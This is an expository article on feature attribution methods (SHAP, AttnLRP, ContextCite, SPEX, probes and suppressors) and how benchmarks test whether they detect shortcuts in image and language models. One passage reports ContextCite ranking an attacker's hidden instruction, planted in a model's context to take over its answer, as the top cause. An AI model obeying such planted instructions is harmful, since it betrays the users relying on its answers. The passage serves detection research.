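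The cue was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue, and it affected only part of the image. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95 percent accurate. Zhou and colleagues expected nearly all of the total attribution score to fall in the altered region. SHAP did better than plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, with an average of 69 percent in that region. But the region covered 40 percent of the image on average, so random scores would have put the same share there.

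The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark, so a correct map should highlight the place where the watermark would have been, even though a user might see nothing unusual there. Because a missing feature can be informative, XAI-TRIS counts the positions of both shapes as informative in the linear and multiplicative tasks, although each image contains only one.

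In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the labels depend partly on the species. Suppose the species alone allows at most 70 percent accuracy, the cue alone allows 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent. The cue adds 50 points if it is added before the species and at least 30 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, so it is at least 40 of the 50 points, or 80 percent. This minimum falls as the species becomes more informative, so the cue's share of the score could fall too. In SHAP's attributions, the share clearly decreased for watermarks, but not for the other cues.

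They also assigned random labels to beer reviews, then planted a shortcut by changing every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network was over 97 percent accurate. Its attention weights control how much each word contributes to its summary of the review. Articles received 8.6 percent of the total weight and made up 7.9 percent of the words, so the weights hardly revealed the shortcut.

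### Whether people notice

A saliency map that highlights a shortcut helps only if the user draws the right conclusion from it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network was 97 percent accurate when shown the backgrounds alone.

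Participants looked at attribution maps and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. They rated a normal model favourably. Their ratings of a model that relied on backgrounds varied widely, and they did not clearly reject it, although they did reject models with other kinds of faults.

Adebayo and colleagues treated the background as the only correct thing to highlight. Zhou and colleagues repeated the training and found that a network could also classify the animals alone with high accuracy, so a map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong. This weakens the scoring of the maps more than the result for users, because a model that classifies an empty sky as a bird is faulty even if it can also classify the bird alone.

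Auditors often have a harder task than the participants did, because they may not know what kind of shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation work poorly when the user does not already suspect the cue. They did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also suggested shortcuts in models that had none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It measures how well explanations separate models with a shortcut from models without one, but an auditor usually has only one model and no clean version to compare it with.

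### If the model uses something else

Designing the data does not determine what a model learns from it. If ten pixels contain the same signal, a network may use only three, and a map that highlights only those three is correct. Several benchmarks therefore try to penalize false positives (high scores on uninformative pixels) more than misses.

The share on informative pixels ignores how the score is divided among those pixels. In the five-pixel example, a map with its whole score on pixel 1 gets a perfect 1 on this measure, while its earth mover's score is 0.88. Wilming and colleagues used a different measure, precision at 90 percent specificity. They set a threshold that at least 90 percent of the uninformative pixels fall below and computed what share of the pixels above it were informative. Informative pixels with low scores can reduce this precision, although Wilming and colleagues say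 they do not affect it. Suppose 5 of 50 uninformative pixels are above the threshold. If 14 informative pixels are also above it, the precision is 74 percent. If the model uses only 5 of those 14 and the rest score low, the precision is 50 percent.

These measures do not help if the model uses uninformative pixels. In the images with suppressors, an accurate classifier uses the upper right corner, so a map that highlights that corner describes the model correctly but still gets a bad score. The benchmark measures whether users can read a map as a list of features associated with the target, so a low score does not show that the map is unfaithful to the model.

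The same problem may affect the planted shortcuts. A network could detect that part of a photograph has been brightened by comparing it with the rest of the image. The surrounding pixels don't predict the label on their own, but they indicate how bright the original photograph was, so they are suppressors. Some of the 31 percent of SHAP's score outside the altered region may therefore fall on pixels the networks used.

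*AttributionLab* (2023) avoids uncertainty about what a network has learned by using a synthetic network as well as synthetic data. For practical use, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the highlighted features that are also associated with the target in a statistical test. This would remove pure suppressors, but also features that are informative only in combination.

### From synthetic images to real data

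A synthetic benchmark can show that a method sometimes highlights suppressors, but not how often this happens in practice. Wilming and colleagues say the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. The researchers chose how strong to make the suppressors in these images, and a different choice would have changed the scores.

The rankings of methods are also unlikely to carry over to other data. PatternNet went from nearly perfect to poor when the shapes moved, and the edge filters failed on brain scans. Clark and colleagues consider the task with moving shapes the most realistic of their four, but the networks could learn it only when the shapes stood out more than most objects in real images do. The networks were also small, with only four layers or blocks.

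Researchers can get more relevant evidence by adding a known cue to their own data. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the actual model, researchers train another model that is guaranteed to use a known cue and check whether the chosen attribution method highlights it. A hospital could do this with its own scans and the same type of network. The result would apply only to the kind of cue the hospital added, so a method that finds a watermark might still miss a difference in blur between two scanners.

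## Attribution in language models

For a language model, the features are tokens and the output is text. An attribution method explains a single number, so users first have to choose one to represent the text.

### Choosing the output

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The simplest quantity to explain is the log-probability of one chosen token. For a whole answer R with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, users can add up the log-probabilities:

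log p(R) = Σ_i log p(r_i | prompt, r₁, …, r_{i−1})

A third option is to compare two answers by subtracting one's log-probability from the other's. Suppose that deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "Rome" as the next token from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.1, because the model is now more likely to begin with "The". The log-probability of "Rome" falls by 0.69, so the sentence looks important. But "Rome" is still three times as likely as "Paris", so the sentence affects how the answer starts but not the relative probability of the two cities. For single tokens, the difference in log-probability equals the difference between the two scores before the softmax, so it also avoids Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to explaining one score alone.

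*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) also explains single statements within a longer answer. It computes the probability of the statement while keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. If the answer begins "The capital is Rome" and continues "Rome lies on the Tiber", the model can copy "Rome" from its own first sentence. The passage in the prompt that led to "Rome" may then get a low score for the second sentence.

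### Removing tokens

Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" produces the opposite statement instead of a neutral one. Many researchers replace words with a mask token. This suits models trained with that token, such as DistilBERT, better than most models that generate text. AtMan leaves the text unchanged and suppresses the model's attention to a token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text, though a later "she" may no longer refer to anyone.

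Removing one token at a time from a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 extra runs of the model, and removing every pair takes 499,500. Each run also takes longer as the prompt grows. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates one-at-a-time removal with less computation, for example by running a smaller model in place of the original. It finds that smaller substitutes give scores less faithful to the original model's.

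### The dispute over attention weights

A transformer's attention weights, which control how much information each token receives from the others, seem to explain the model's output without extra computation. In 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged the use of these weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. The weights can mislead, partly because each one multiplies a second quantity, the token's value, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value near zero contributes almost nothing. Attention can still be a useful rough guide. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the weights over the whole network, the scores came close to those of their own method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

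### Relevance propagation through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. Its original rules do not cover attention and normalization, which transformers use throughout. Ali and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by stopping the relevance at the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations also left out the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for all of these parts.

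Suppose a token attends to two tokens. The model gives them attention scores of 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are 4 and 2, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. If the relevance of this output is also 3.5, AttnLRP distributes it as follows:

1. Each product receives its share of the sum, so the first gets 3 and the second gets 0.5.
2. Each product splits its relevance equally between the weight and the value. The two weights get 1.5 and 0.25, and so do the two values. This equals the Shapley value for a product with a baseline of zero.
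3. The relevance of the weights moves back through the softmax to the attention scores by the rule below.

relevance of score i = x_i × (R_i − s_i × Σ_j R_j)

Here x_i is the attention score, s_i is the weight and R_i is the relevance of that weight. The first score gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75) = 0.21 and the second gets 0, so most of the 1.75 that reached the weights is not passed on to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the softmax gives positive weights even when all the scores are zero, so part of each weight does not come from the scores. They assign the remaining relevance to a bias, as the original method does with constants in other layers.

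Normalization divides a token's internal values by a measure of their typical size. Doubling all the values leaves the result the same, so gradient times input would give them scores that add up to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance would be lost. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance back unchanged. Ali and colleagues had already used this rule as a heuristic. Achtibat and colleagues derived it from deep Taylor decomposition, but they chose different reference points for the softmax and for normalization. Sixt and Landgraf's warning that the choice of reference point can justify many maps therefore applies here, and AttnLRP's performance is a stronger argument for it than the derivation.

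Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance and measured the area between the curve for removing the least relevant first and the curve for removing the most relevant first. A larger area is better. These are the results for LLaMa 2-7b:

| Method | Classifying film reviews | Predicting the next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
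| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer to a reading comprehension question. With Mixtral 8x7b, it did in 96 percent of cases for AttnLRP and 50 percent for Ali and colleagues' rules. But the area AtMan highlighted overlapped more with the answer than AttnLRP's did (0.83 against 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match). The test assumes that the model used only the marked words, which they acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

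AttnLRP's main practical advantage is that it needs at most two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens, though it uses more memory than removal methods. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version that multiplies the input by a modified gradient and takes a single backward pass.

### ContextCite

Unlike AttnLRP, ContextCite needs only the probability of an answer under different prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want to find the parts of a prompt that caused a statement, which may differ from the parts that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the statement, but the misread one caused it. The method has four steps:

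1. Divide the context into d parts, usually sentences. A mask v records each part as kept (1) or deleted (0).
2. Draw n random masks in which each sentence has an even chance of being kept.
3. For each mask, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to y = log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model to these values with the Lasso. The weight of each sentence is its score.

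The Lasso minimizes

average over masks of (y − b − Σ_j w_j × v_j)² + λ × Σ_j |w_j|

where b is a constant and λ determines how strongly the fit favours weights of zero. In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences with only 32 masks. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 values, but the Lasso can do so approximately if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often the case.

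Random masks also help when two sentences in the context state the same fact. Deleting one sentence at a time would give both a score of 0, as occlusion does in the OR model, but random masks sometimes delete both, and the output then changes, which shows that they matter.

To evaluate the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. They also deleted sentences at random and tested how well the remaining sentences' summed scores predicted the ranking of the answer's probabilities. Across two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat one-at-a-time deletion, attention, gradients and text similarity on both Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini.

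In another experiment, the context contained an instruction that an attacker had hidden there to take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked this instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. This is a favourable case for a sparse linear model, because a successful attack usually makes one passage dominate the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adapts the same procedure to individual tokens, which means many more features.

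### Interactions between tokens

A linear model cannot represent how words change each other's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model's score for positive sentiment is 3 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them, and 0 with neither. Each word has a Shapley value of 1.5, so both look positive, although either word alone lowers the score. An explanation with interactions assigns −1 to each word and +5 to the pair.

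SPEX searches for such interactions using a Fourier transform, which writes the output as a sum over sets of words:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T)

Here S is the set of words that remain, and |S∩T| counts how many of them belong to T. In the example, F is −0.75 for each word alone and 1.25 for the pair. A text of n words has 2ⁿ such coefficients, but SPEX relies on most of them being close to zero. It chooses its masks so that it can compute, from the outputs, the sum of the coefficients in each of 256 random groups, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. It then shifts the masks, which flips the signs of some coefficients, depending on the words in their sets. The pattern of flips identifies the set, and an error-correcting code allows for some errors. With the paper's settings, which use three different groupings, a text of 1,000 words requires roughly 38,000 runs.

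*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this number about tenfold. It builds on the observation that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the sets with one word fewer usually do too. This held for more than 80 percent of those smaller sets in a sample of inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Decision trees suit this structure because they add one word at a time. ProxySPEX fits a combination of trees to the outputs for random masks, then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest (about 200 are enough).

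Butler and colleagues tested it on these tasks:

| Task | Model | Features in each input |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256 to 512 words |
| Questions about several Wikipedia articles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 to 128 sentences |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256 to 512 words |
| Images with captions | CLIP | 60 to 85 image patches and words |

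The measure of faithfulness was R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts for new random masks. ProxySPEX improved on the Lasso by about 15 to 25 percent on average. Kang and colleagues reported that SPEX improved on methods without interactions by up to 20 percent. The random masks in both studies remove about half of the features, so R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to badly damaged text.

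This also helps explain why SHAP's R² on the measure was below zero, worse than always predicting the average. Completeness ensures that SHAP scores match the model's output for the full and empty inputs, but most test masks are far from both.

The number of runs is still high, at about 37,000 for a 512-word text with the largest setting that Butler and colleagues tested. The extra runs are easiest to justify when scores for single words are misleading, as in a puzzle that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, but the model still gave the wrong answer 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version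 of the puzzle.

### Attribution inside the model

Researchers also apply attribution to a model's internal values. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these values as a long list of quantities called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Many latents seem to correspond to a recognisable concept. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP identifies the latents that affect a language model's behaviour.

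The researchers used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 latents from its seventh layer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sentiment of a film review from the latents at the last token, and computed SHAP scores for it. They then steered the language model by increasing one latent at a time and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlation between scores and steering effects for 116 latents. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

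| Score | Size of effect, steering last token | Size of effect, steering all tokens | Direction, steering last token | Direction, steering all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | 0.241* | −0.054 | 0.034 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.134 | 0.410* | 0.356* |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279* | 0.210 | −0.157 | −0.005 |

SHAP scores weakly predicted the size of the steering effects but did not predict their direction. The scores describe only the last token, while the steering was applied to every token. Restricting it to the last token raised the correlations for size only slightly. With 116 latents, a correlation must exceed about 0.18 to be significant, even without correction. In ten repetitions with 20 random latents each, no result remained significant after correction.

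The failure to predict direction has a simpler explanation than a fault in SHAP. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over many sentences. For a linear probe, this average is

probe weight × (average of the latent in the 2,000 scored sentences − its average in 100 background sentences)

Both groups are random samples of the same reviews, so sampling error accounts for most of the difference between their averages and largely determines the sign of the score. SHAP scores for individual sentences do not have this problem, but their correlation with the direction of the effect was only 0.144 for the linear probe in a test on 100 sentences, which switched off active latents at every token.

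Another mismatch in all of these results is that the scores explain the probe, while the steering effects come from the language model, which does not contain the probe. A latent can help a probe classify sentiment even if the language model's later layers never use it.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also added a sentiment word to neutral sentences and deleted one from others. The probability that a latent changed by the edit scored higher than an unchanged one was 0.79 for added words but only 0.52, close to chance, for deleted ones. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that their planted watermarks were easier to detect when present than when absent.

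### Suppressors in probes

The weights of a probe have the same problem as those of any other linear model. Suppose one hidden unit contains sentiment (−1 or 1) plus the length of the sentence, and a second contains only the length. Length is independent of sentiment and has a variance of 4, measured from its average. Each unit also has its own noise with a variance of 1. The best linear probe computes

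5 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2

The best linear probe is 77 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for unit 1 alone. A researcher who ranked units by their probe weights would conclude that unit 2 also represents sentiment. But unit 2's average is the same for positive and negative sentences, so the difference between the class averages is (2, 0). The probe's pattern is proportional to this difference, so it gives unit 2 a score of zero.

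The distinction also matters for steering. Adding the probe's weights to the hidden units would raise unit 1 and lower unit 2, changing what the model represents about length as well, while adding the difference between the class averages would change only unit 1. Neither calculation shows whether later layers use these units. Testing that requires an intervention. Sparse probes can include suppressors too, and Xie and Al-Moubayed selected their 116 latents partly for having nonzero weights in such a probe.

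### Testing tokens for suppressors

Tokens can be suppressors too. Suppose some critics rate films out of 5 and others out of 10, and the choice of scale is unrelated to a film's quality. In "4 out of 5", the token "5" carries no information about quality on its own, but a model needs it to interpret the "4". A method that highlights the "5" would score better on a removal test.

None of the language-model experiments described here planted such tokens. The closest benchmark is GECOBench, by Wilming and colleagues, which uses a gender-balanced text dataset in which the words that reveal gender are known. Haufe and colleagues describe the dataset as a way to measure explanation performance and bias, not specifically the effect of suppressors. In GECOBench, a high score on an unrelated word counts as an error whether or not the model uses that word to cancel noise. Researchers could isolate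 suppression by generating two sets of reviews, one in which every critic uses the same scale and one in which the scales vary, then checking whether the scale token's score rises only in the second set.
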